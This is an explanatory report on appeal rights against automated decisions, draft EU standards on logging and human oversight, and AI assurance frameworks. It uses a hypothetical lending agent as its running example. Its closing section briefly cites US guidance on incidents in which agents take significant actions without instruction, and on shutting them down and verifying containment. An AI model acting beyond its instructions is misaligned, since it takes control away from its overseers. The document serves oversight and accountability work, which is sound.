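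Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles an affected person to an explanation, but not to a review or reversal of the decision. It sets no deadline for the explanation and applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The GDPR would normally take precedence if the decision was solely automated, and the Consumer Credit Directive probably would too for a consumer loan. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it remains secondary to the GDPR. This seems right for consumer loans. The article could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after studying an AI ranking, because Article 22 of the GDPR would probably not help the applicant.

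Enforcement is also weak. The AI Act's list of fines covers deployers that breach Article 26 but omits Article 86, so the penalty for refusing to explain a decision depends on national law. The 2026 amendment, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the AI Office fine companies it supervises for breaching any provision of the Act. However, the Office supervises a deployer only if that company or its group also provided the system, and most systems from regulated financial institutions are outside its remit.

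### Does Article 86 have any effect before December 2027?

The legislators did not postpone Article 86, so the right it grants formally applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page shows. A consumer manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium, written before the amendment, also gives August 2026.

The postponed classification rules and the exemption for older systems are obstacles to applying Article 86, as they are to applying the duty to report serious incidents. The case for applying Article 86 now is slightly stronger than for the reporting duty, because it refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III" and the legislators did not postpone the annex. Even so, a lender using an agent today most likely has no duty under Article 86 to give anyone an explanation.

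### Complaints under Article 85

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant does not have to be the person affected, so a charity could complain on the basis of its own research. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but it does not have to decide the individual case. The AI Office may use its powers in response to a complaint before it opens a formal investigation.

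*Section 4*, an unofficial guide to the Act's remedies, describes those remedies as the most likely source of scrutiny that does not begin with a regulator. That may prove true, but if an authority makes a lender fix its system a year after a complaint, the fix does not get the complainant her loan.

### The loan applicant's route through EU law

Suppose the agent refused the woman in January 2028 because it confused her with someone of the same name who has an unpaid debt. Her country has transposed the Consumer Credit Directive, so the refusal letter should mention the automated processing. Article 26(11) of the AI Act separately requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them. Her challenge can already fail at this stage if the letter says only that she did not meet the lender's criteria and the notice about AI is on page 14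 of the terms.

If she asks why, the lender may answer "your credit history". Her credit history is clean, so she can't tell what to dispute. An access request under Article 15 of the GDPR might help, because the lender must give her a copy of her data and any available information about its source. The copy would probably show the debt in February, but it may not by October, after both companies have deleted their logs.

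Once she knows about the debt, she can send the lender proof of her date of birth. She can also ask the credit bureau to correct its file, but this does not reopen her application. She has to ask the lender separately for a review, and a borrower who assumes the bureau will arrange one may lose months.

The review can fail if the lender gives it to the officer who approved the refusal, or if the officer simply reruns the agent on the same bureau data. Neither the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive expressly forbids either practice.

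Even a good review may not get her the loan. The lender could admit the mistake and still refuse her on another lawful ground, such as a fall in her income since January. If she has meanwhile borrowed €4,000 elsewhere for a year at 14% instead of 9%, and repays it all at the end, the mistake has cost her about €200 in extra interest. Few lawyers would take a case over that amount, so the out-of-court dispute procedure that member states must provide for consumer credit is likely to be more useful to her than a court.

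### The UK, California and Canada

When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires it to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article sets no deadline for reviewing the decision, but since June 2026 companies have had to have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

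California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that, before a decision, a business must announce that it plans to use the technology, describe how it works and offer an alternative process to people who opt out. The business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. After the decision, a person can request the output about her and learn how the system produced it and how the business used it.

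An opt-out lets a person avoid a wrong automated decision, but they have to use it before they have any reason to distrust the system. An appeal lets them challenge the decision once they have a reason, though it may already have begun to harm them. The business generally chooses which of the two to offer, so many people will have only one. They also cannot sue under the privacy statute if a business ignores these rules.

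Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments but not to private lenders. A department must give people notice before an automated decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards. It must also tell them about any recourse available. This last duty does not create new appeals, so someone refused a benefit can challenge the refusal only as far as other law allows. For high-impact systems, a person must make the final decision.

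### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about lending, employment, housing and several other matters, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

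Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives a company 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. The person can then ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate data, and for "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. The right to correction does not cover scores or predictions, so the woman in the loan case could have the wrong debt corrected but would need the review to deal with the score calculated from it. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months for logs.

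The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that a company must answer a request for more information within 15 days. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review, without help from AI, within 45 days. A person who receives a disclosure 30 days after a decision and requests a review that day might not get a result until 75 days after the decision.

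The right to a review depends heavily on what "commercially reasonable" means. The draft rules contained a presumption in favour of review for decisions about a "basic human need", and SIFMA (2026), an association of US financial firms, asked the Attorney General to clarify that lending decisions are not covered. Reviewing a decision on a small loan can cost more than the lender would earn from the loan, so a lender could argue that borrowers with the smallest loans have the weakest claim to a review.

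*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the earlier version of the law in April 2026. Colorado cannot enforce the current version until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Even then, only the Attorney General can enforce it, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct the violation. The privacy group EPIC criticises the law because individuals cannot sue under it and many likely users of the technology are exempt.

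The Attorney General has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind him. Borrowers have reason to worry if he keeps it, because a single honest but wrong refusal is neither egregious nor intentional.

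### Two fuller procedures

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account for breaking its rules must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the facts, the rule the platform relied on, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the decision. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone.

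A user who still disagrees can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. Its decision does not bind the platform, which is a serious weakness, but the user still gets an independent opinion. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint and dispute procedures.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It applies to decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having a manager approve the result. A worker can ask for an explanation from a contact person with the training and authority to give one. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. If the platform suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay him, it must give him written reasons by the day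 the decision takes effect. He can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where this is impossible, offer adequate compensation.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private platform.

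### The laws compared

| Law | Learning that AI was used | Explanation | Challenge | Review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, if solely automated | Logic and likely consequences | Yes | Human intervention | Compensation for infringements |
| AI Act, Articles 26, 85 and 86 | Yes, for Annex III systems | System's role and main elements of the decision | Complaint to an authority | None | None for the individual |
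| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, on refusal | Logic, risks and effect on the decision | Yes | By the lender | New decision possible; out-of-court procedure |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Yes, if solely automated | Information about the decision | Yes | Human intervention | Compensation for infringements |
| California | Yes, before use | The output and how the system produced it | Opt-out or appeal | Only if the business offers an appeal | Reversal possible on appeal; no private lawsuit |
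| Colorado | Yes, before use | System's role; more on request | Yes | If commercially reasonable | Reversal possible; no private lawsuit |
| Canadian directive | Yes, before the decision | Yes | Existing appeals only | Depends on other law | Depends on other law |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, in the statement of reasons | Facts and rule applied | Free for six months | Staff, then an outside body | Reversal; outside decision not binding |
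| Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes, in writing for serious decisions | Yes | By the platform, within two weeks | Correction or compensation |

The two platform laws cover all five steps, even though platforms make enormous numbers of decisions. This weakens the argument that a company with many customers cannot offer everyone a proper appeal. But platforms can usually restore a post at little cost, while a lender that reverses a refusal risks not being repaid.

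### What the laws leave vague

None of the credit or data protection rules defines exactly how specific an explanation must be, although courts have begun to interpret the GDPR's wording. "Your credit history" and "an unpaid debt of €1,900 that the bureau recorded in March" could both describe the main reason for the same refusal, but only the second gives the woman a specific claim to deny. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. SIFMA asked that companies be allowed to disclose data sources by category when they cannot trace each one. A company with poor records could then give a vaguer explanation than one with good records, and the category "credit bureaus" would not tell the woman which bureau to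 contact.

Deadlines for responding vary: the Platform Work Directive sets two weeks, while Article 86 of the AI Act sets none. A short deadline matters most when the loss grows with time, as it does for a courier who cannot work. But it can lead to a hasty review, particularly if the company must wait for a credit bureau to check its file.

The reviewer's independence receives even less attention. Outside the Digital Services Act, the reviewer usually works for the company whose decision is under review. Colorado's August draft went further than most, and according to the law firm Seyfarth's summary, it said the reviewer should, where feasible, be independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate. "Where feasible" could excuse a lender with only one loan officer, though such a lender could pay another firm to review its few disputed cases.

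The burden of proof is also unclear. The GDPR requires a lender to be able to show that its data is accurate, which suggests that it should have to check whether the debt is hers. But no law in the table expressly requires a company to prove on review that its decision was right. Colorado's rules do create a presumption, but it only affects whether the law covers a decision. As Staney describes for hiring, if an employer saw an AI score before deciding, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision, and the employer must produce evidence to the contrary.

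These laws also generally do not suspend a decision while someone reviews it. This makes little difference to a person refused a loan, because suspending the refusal would not give them the money. It matters far more when a platform closes an account or an agency stops a benefit. The GDPR lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data restrict its use while the company checks it, but a refusal the company has already issued still stands.

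### Do appeals burden the wrong people?

Individual appeals put the work of correcting a mistake on the person it harmed. That person has to read the notice, write letters and wait, which people with little time or a poor command of the language are less likely to do. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 200 applications a year. If one in twenty of those applicants appeals and every appeal succeeds, 190 mistakes remain. The lender may then cite its appeals procedure as proof that it treats customers fairly. This is an argument for regulators to spend their effort on audits that correct the system for everyone.

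But appeals can bring in information that an audit lacks. An auditor who compares the woman's refusal with her file would find an unpaid debt and a decision that follows from it, and would probably pass the case, because only she knows that the debt is not hers. If all ten successful appeals concerned other people's debts, they would reveal a fault in how the agent matches names, which an audit based on the same bureau data could easily miss.

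The reply is persuasive about detecting errors, but the 190 people who never appealed get no help unless the lender looks for them. Some laws reduce the burden on individuals. The GDPR allows non-profit organisations to act for people, and the Platform Work Directive lets workers' representatives request reviews where national law permits. The Digital Services Act makes platforms publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, so outsiders can see where mistakes are common.

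A lender that confirms one mix-up could search its other refusals for debts with the wrong date of birth and reopen those decisions without waiting for complaints. The GDPR's accuracy principle arguably requires this, but none of the appeal rights in the table expressly does.

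## How draft European standards turn the legal duties into engineering requirements

The AI Act requires "appropriate" traceability and effective oversight. An engineer building the loan agent needs more specific instructions, such as which events to record and how quickly an officer must be able to react. The Act leaves these details to harmonised standards, most of which are still drafts. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. The law sets the result, called an essential requirement, and a standard describes one way to achieve it.

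### How a standard acquires legal effect

The Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent CEN and CENELEC its first request on AI in 2023 and a revised one in 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the final text.

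A published standard gains legal effect under the Act only after the European Commission has reviewed it, found that it reflects the law accurately, and cited it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, the presumption of compliance applies and the burden of proof shifts to the authorities. An annex to the standard shows which clause corresponds to which legal requirement.

Suppose an authority thinks the loan agent's logs record too little. If the software company designed its own logging scheme, it has to justify it under Article 12. If it followed a cited standard, the authority has to show that the logs still fall short of the Act, which is much harder when the Act's only test is "appropriate".

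According to the European Commission's standardisation request, the presumption extends only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. Those requirements concern the system's design and documentation, so a lender that buys a compliant agent must still meet its own duties under Article 26.

The draft quality management standard in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists four routes to compliance that a provider may combine: cited harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts), other standards, and other technical solutions. Its example of the last is a method that a maker of fall detectors develops itself from an in-depth risk assessment.

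### Which standards are ready

The prefix "pr" marks a European draft. The table shows the latest known stage of the standards most relevant to logging and oversight.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Provider's quality management system | Formal vote closed 11 June 2026; publication planned for 4 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging (international) | Final draft by June 2026 |
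| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (European) | Public enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft; German edition issued 7 August 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Still a draft in May 2026 |

EN 18286 appears to be the only one of these standards that CEN and CENELEC had published by October 2026. The Commission had not cited it by June, and apparently had not cited any standard for the AI Act by early December.

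EN 18286's planned publication date is about ten months after its enquiry draft. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would appear around June 2027, six months before the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring. In those six months, the Commission would have to review the standard and providers would have to build to it. A sensible provider will start from the drafts and accept that it may have to redo some of the work.

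In February 2026, the European Commission said it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It was not planning common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

The Commission could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, as it stood because it found that the standard has a different objective from the Act and treats risk differently. EN 18286 was written to fit the Act. Its draft defines risk in terms of harm to people, property or the environment, and quality as compliance with the Act, leaving out customer satisfaction. The definition of risk matters in lending, where wrongly refusing a loan may pose a trivial risk to the lender's business but a serious one to the applicant.

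### What the logging drafts require

Two standards cover logging. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one adapts it to the Act and provides the annex on which the presumption of conformity depends. A provider that wants the presumption will therefore need both. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, also relies on the risk management and quality management standards, so a delay to one standard could delay the others.

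The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, published as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the technical detail. It describes events, such as a prediction, an error or an interaction with a user, as recorded occurrences linked to a specific moment. A log entry can consist of a timestamp, the source of the entry, an event-type code, the data itself and an indication of severity. The draft includes a user overriding the system as an example of an event, so a log can record the overseer's actions as well as the software's.

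In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft, log entries about events *should* have timestamps, and their order *should* match the order of events where technically feasible. Any timestamp *shall* be as accurate as the type of event and the system's purpose require. A provider could therefore omit timestamps from some entries without breaching this clause, although an agent's log would be nearly useless without them.

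#### Selecting events by risk

The draft requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which relevant ones to log. It does not require a system to log everything. The provider must also consider the most effective and efficient way to manage the risk, since logging costs money and can slow a system down. The logging frequency can vary too, so a provider might record inputs more often during a cyberattack.

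Three kinds of trigger can create an entry: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Triggers from ordinary operation include software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. Automated monitoring may detect bias, drift or inputs outside the system's intended range.

Article 12 does not specify whether an agent's tool calls count as events. The draft offers some support for counting them, because the information to be logged can include communication between a system and its components and the use of external data. A query to a credit bureau fits that description well. But because the draft uses the word "can", it allows this reading without requiring it.

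The functions must also make it possible to trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. For the loan agent, this might mean tracing a refusal to the bureau's answer that caused it. A provider could use any of the three conditions to justify leaving the link out.

In return for this freedom, the provider must use the technical documentation to justify its criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of any timestamps, and any limits that result from privacy or scarce storage. It must also specify what happens when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. An auditor could then challenge the provider's reasoning even where the standard sets no figure.

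The European draft adds a structure that follows Article 12. It introduces the concept of an event, ties its general requirements to levels of traceability, and groups events by purpose: hazardous situations, other risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring, and monitoring by the deployer. Separate clauses cover remote biometric identification. A clause on continual reassessment suggests that the choice of events is not final. This makes sense because, according to the international draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running.

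#### Storage and protection

Article 12 does not require tamper-evident logs. The international draft comes closer, but its general requirements do not mandate a particular technique. Under the draft, the organisation *shall* identify what is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its logs, and logging *can* include checking that nobody has tampered with the data. A provider that concludes it needs no such check would have to defend that conclusion, which seems difficult for a system whose logs may become evidence against its owner.

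Both drafts have further clauses on storage. The international draft deals separately with access for third parties, organisations that use AI systems and organisations that provide them. The European draft covers retention, log protection and privacy. The technical documentation must include data retention policies, so a provider that chooses to keep logs for six months would at least have to document that choice.

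### How the human oversight draft is organised

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of prEN 18229-3, shows which problems the draft addresses, but not how strict its requirements are. Several headings concern matters that Article 14 leaves vague.

Oversight starts with risk management, where the provider's tasks include identifying risk scenarios, considering the reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting measures. The draft divides these measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

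One subclause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. This subclause and the category of retrospective review suggest that the drafters do not regard every system that acts too fast for its overseers as unlawful. This only weakly supports the looser reading of Article 14, because the subclause might impose demanding conditions.

Another part of the draft is headed "Overload and conflict". None of the laws discussed earlier sets a maximum workload, but a standard could at least make providers consider how many alerts a person can handle. The draft also has separate subclauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it, while Article 14 mentions only awareness. If the final text makes testing compulsory, a provider that follows the standard will have to produce evidence that the Act does not expressly require.

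The draft lists four functions for intervention: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The first three repeat verbs from Article 14, and the fourth concerns the "safe state", which the Act mentions but does not define.

When a provider leaves an oversight measure to the deployer, the draft covers the conditions for doing so and limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after other measures. This may make it harder for a provider to sell an unsafe system and rely on lengthy instructions to manage the danger. For biometric identification, the draft includes technical means to prevent unreviewed results and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other, which could reduce the risk that both make the same mistake.

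A separate international document, ISO/IEC 42105, covers the same subject but offers guidance rather than requirements. Following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

### The drafts applied to the loan agent

The following example shows how a provider might use the two drafts, but does not summarize their requirements. The groups come from the European logging draft, while the events are invented.

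| Purpose of logging | Plausible events for the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations | The credit bureau returns a debt with a different date of birth; the software blocks a tool call |
| Other risks, including to fundamental rights | An applicant's credit history is from a country the model has rarely seen; a bias monitor raises an alert |
| Possible substantial modifications | A new model version, a changed prompt or an additional tool |
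| Post-market monitoring | The outcome of each application; a refusal that a later review reverses |
| The lender's own monitoring | An officer opens a file, approves a refusal, overrides one or stops the agent |

The first entry would be the most useful to the woman in the loan case, because an officer could use it to find her problem in a minute. It might read: "10 January 2028, 10:42:07; credit bureau tool; identity mismatch; two dates of birth; high severity."

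The provider's risk analysis determines whether that entry exists. If the provider listed mistaken identity as a hazard, the agent compares the dates and records the difference. If the provider considered only fraud and model drift, the agent may record only that the query succeeded. A documented, risk-based choice of events could produce either log.

Choosing an oversight measure needs similar judgement. A person can't realistically monitor every step continuously, because the agent makes about 100 tool calls a minute. Retrospective review alone would find her mistake only after the refusal letter had gone out. An alert that pauses the application when the two dates of birth differ seems best, with retrospective review of a sample to catch errors that trigger no alert.

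An officer's time to act would depend on when the lender sends the letters. If they go out at 5 p.m., an officer alerted at 10 a.m. has seven hours, but one alerted at 4:55 p.m. has five minutes. The lender could remove this problem by holding every letter with an open alert until the officer has dealt with the alert.

It would not remove the workload. At 200 applications an hour, alerts on 3% of them produce six cases an hour, which gives a single officer ten minutes for each. If the provider makes the alerts more sensitive and 15% of applications trigger one, the officer has two minutes for each. He may then catch fewer errors than before, even though the system reports more of them.

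The four functions would work as follows. The human overseer would disregard the agent's output by assessing the application himself. He would override a refusal by replacing it with an offer before it takes effect, and reverse a refusal that has already taken effect by withdrawing it. The safe state could be the one described earlier, which keeps unfinished applications open.

### What the standards leave to the provider

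A risk-based standard more often specifies how a provider should decide than what it should decide, because a fixed list of events would be too long for some high-risk systems and too short for others. Oversight thresholds are left open for the same reason.

But the method allows honest providers to reach different results. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and severity does not have to be a number. For fundamental rights, severity includes the number of people affected, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether it falls on children or others who are disproportionately at risk.

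If the agent confuses one applicant in 5,000 with somebody else, it will misidentify 20 people among 100,000 applications a year. One provider might consider this a small risk because few people suffer and each can apply to another lender. Another might consider it serious because most of those people will never discover why they were refused. The definition doesn't clearly rule out either view.

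This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's checklist for standards, which requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests to be reproducible and objectively verifiable. An interim review in February 2025 found problems with the drafts, including the level of detail in their technical requirements.

The same checklist says that requirements should concern the product, not a company's competence or resources. A standard can easily require a screen that shows two dates of birth side by side, but it is less suited to requiring that a lender employ enough officers to look at the screen. The Act does not set a minimum time for each file or a maximum number of files, and the finished standards probably won't set them for lenders either.

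#### No standard for challenging a decision

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including logging, transparency, human oversight and quality management. Contestability is not one of them, and it does not appear in the contents lists of either part of prEN 18229. It is omitted because the Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems do not include a right of appeal. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, but the presumption of compliance does not extend to it.

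Some clauses touch on complaints and redress. The international logging draft mentions "user redress" as one possible objective of logging, but it defines an "AI user" as someone who uses AI products or services, which describes the lender better than the applicant. In the draft of EN 18286, a complaint includes any claim that a system has caused harm, so the applicant's would count, and an annex deals with consulting affected people about their fundamental rights. But the standard covers the provider's quality management, so it might lead the software company to fix the agent without leading the lender to reconsider her loan.

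A provider could therefore comply with every requested standard and sell an agent with no appeals procedure. The standards can still make an appeal easier, because a reviewer needs a readable log and a working way to reverse a refusal. They leave the lender to decide who conducts the review, how long it takes and what evidence the applicant may see.

### Who should write the rules?

Technical standards can draw on the expertise of people who build AI systems and know which requirements are feasible. Legislators are poorly placed to specify the data structure of a log or the timing of an alert, and they could not amend the Act every time agents changed. A shared standard also spares hundreds of providers from inventing their own schemes and gives authorities a benchmark to compare them against.

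The objection is that some of these details determine how well people's rights protect them. If a standard lets a provider omit the mismatch between two dates of birth, the applicant loses the best evidence of the error. Standards are formally voluntary, but the presumption gives companies a strong reason to follow them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, made this argument in a complaint to the European Ombudsman in July 2025.

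The group relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The group argued that the process of drafting them should be equally open. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make minutes and working documents public. It also said a few large companies dominate the work.

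The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments do not require access to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's expert groups would exclude the companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

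On the first point, the law is less settled than the Commission suggests in its reply. In April, the European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The argument about conflicts of interest is stronger, but it answers only one of the group's demands, because a company's engineer can take part in drafting and still have her employer's name published.

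The evidence on whether industry dominates JTC 21 is limited. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure combines four groups and does not show who drafts the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission has no official statistics. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check either side's claim, which is a reason to publish experts' affiliations.

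Civil society does take part, however. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment standards. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. EU grants pay for much of this participation, although the Commission acknowledges that long procedures and costs remain obstacles.

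The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). In her view, the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that transparency is important for measures that play such a large role in applying EU law, and suggested ways the Commission could encourage more of it. Her office announced the decision two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

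The Commission had apparently not responded publicly to the suggestions by early December, so its February reply remains the best guide to its position. In that reply, it described the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC as a matter for those organisations.

The decision partly supports each side. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private standards bodies, so her decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that the drafting process is open enough. But her finding that the Commission's review is meaningful counters the claim that private bodies have the last word. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after citation.

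That safeguard works best when a standard clearly contradicts the Act. It is weaker where the Act uses only the word "appropriate", because several levels of logging may fit that word. The Commission says it may not interfere in technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements, so the committee chooses the level. A trade union or consumer group that wants the loan agent to record mismatched dates of birth has its best chance to influence that choice before the final vote, and it needs to know that the question is on the agenda.

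## What assurance frameworks ask organisations to prove

A lender that has followed every relevant standard may still have to convince a regulator, a business partner or its own board that its loan agent works as described. Assurance means producing and checking the evidence for this. Auditors usually examine one control at a time. A control is any measure that limits a particular risk, such as the lender's rule that an officer must approve every refusal before the letter goes out.

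### On paper, by design and in practice

An auditor can ask whether that rule exists on paper, whether its design would catch wrong refusals, and whether it worked over a period.

To check that it exists on paper, she collects the written policy, its version history, the name of the manager who approved it and the officer's job description. This may take her an afternoon.

To assess the design, she does a walkthrough, following one refusal from the agent's score to the finished letter. She tries to send a letter without approval in a test copy of the system, and she finds out who can switch off the approval step. Then she compares the number of refusals with the officer's working hours, because the step is badly designed if one officer receives 900 files a day, even if nobody can bypass it.

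To find out whether a control worked, an auditor needs records from the whole period. Suppose the only trained officer takes two weeks off in August, and a manager switches off the approval step so that letters don't pile up. When the auditor visits in October, the policy is in order and the software blocks her unapproved test letter. Only the August records show that hundreds of refusals went out without review.

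Auditors rarely read every file, so the size of the sample matters. If officers skip 5% of reviews, a random sample of 25 refusals has a 28% chance of containing no skipped review. With 60 refusals, the chance falls to about 5%. The auditor should draw the sample from all applications that ended without an offer, including those the agent closed as incomplete, because a list of approvals leaves out the cases that no one approved.

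In the US, accountants issue SOC 2 reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A lender that receives a SOC 2 report from its software supplier should check the type before relying on it.

### The five properties in the NIST and ISO frameworks

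NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the outcomes an organisation should achieve into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 has clauses that every certified organisation must meet and an annex of controls, whose numbers begin with A. The table shows the closest matches in the two documents for each property. Its entries for evidence and missing thresholds are interpretations, since neither document lists them.

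| Property | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | Typical evidence | Missing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | MEASURE 2.4: monitor the system and its components in production | A.6.2.8: keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | Complete log of a sampled refusal, with the model version | Which events to log, and in how much detail |
| Human oversight | MAP 3.5: define, assess and document oversight processes; GOVERN 3.2: define roles | A.3.2: roles; A.9.2: processes for responsible use | Training records, workloads, overrides, results of planted errors | Time per file; share of errors a reviewer must catch |
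| Bounded autonomy | MAP 3.3: specify the scope of use; MANAGE 2.4: be able to override or deactivate the system | A.9.4: keep to the intended use | Permission settings, blocked calls, a shutdown drill | Which actions need approval; how fast a stop must work |
| Contestability | MEASURE 3.3: let people report problems and appeal; MANAGE 4.1: include appeal and override in monitoring plans | A.8.3: let outsiders report adverse effects | Complaint files, response times, reversed decisions | Deadline, reviewer's independence, remedy |
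| Evidence preservation | MANAGE 4.3: track incidents and errors and communicate them | Clause 7.5: control documented information; A.6.2.8 | Retention schedule, a test of restoring old logs, integrity checks | Retention period; protection against tampering |

Some NIST outcomes require more than others. A lender could achieve much of MAP 3.5 with a good procedure and a meeting to assess it. MANAGE 2.4 requires that the means of deactivating a faulty system be "in place and applied", and that the people responsible understand their role. An auditor would therefore want to see a shutdown drill and speak to the employee who would have to shut the system down at night.

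NIST goes further on contestability than the draft European standards, which have no section on appeals. Under MEASURE 3.3, an organisation should also build appeals into its evaluation of the system. The lender would then count proven mix-ups when measuring the agent's accuracy.

However, organisations may choose only some of the outcomes, and NIST says that the suggested actions are not a checklist. A lender could describe itself as "aligned with NIST" after adopting MAP 3.5 and ignoring MEASURE 3.3. The claim means little until the lender specifies which outcomes it adopted and how it checked them.

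The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has issued a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. It treats human-in-the-loop controls, testing, auditability and internal audit as separate components, so a bank with good test results should still expect questions about its human reviewers.

#### Revisions in 2026

Version 1.0 of the NIST framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) page, the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of the outcomes in the table mentions these subjects, so that instruction alone should not affect them, though NIST could still reword or renumber them. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, and ISO does not appear to have issued a newer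 edition.

New US guidance partly addresses evidence preservation, which the NIST framework covers least thoroughly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions without instruction. (Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI because of a presidential order of 29 September, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*) The practices include collecting and retaining evidence, shutting down the undesired activity, and verifying containment before the agent resumes work. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

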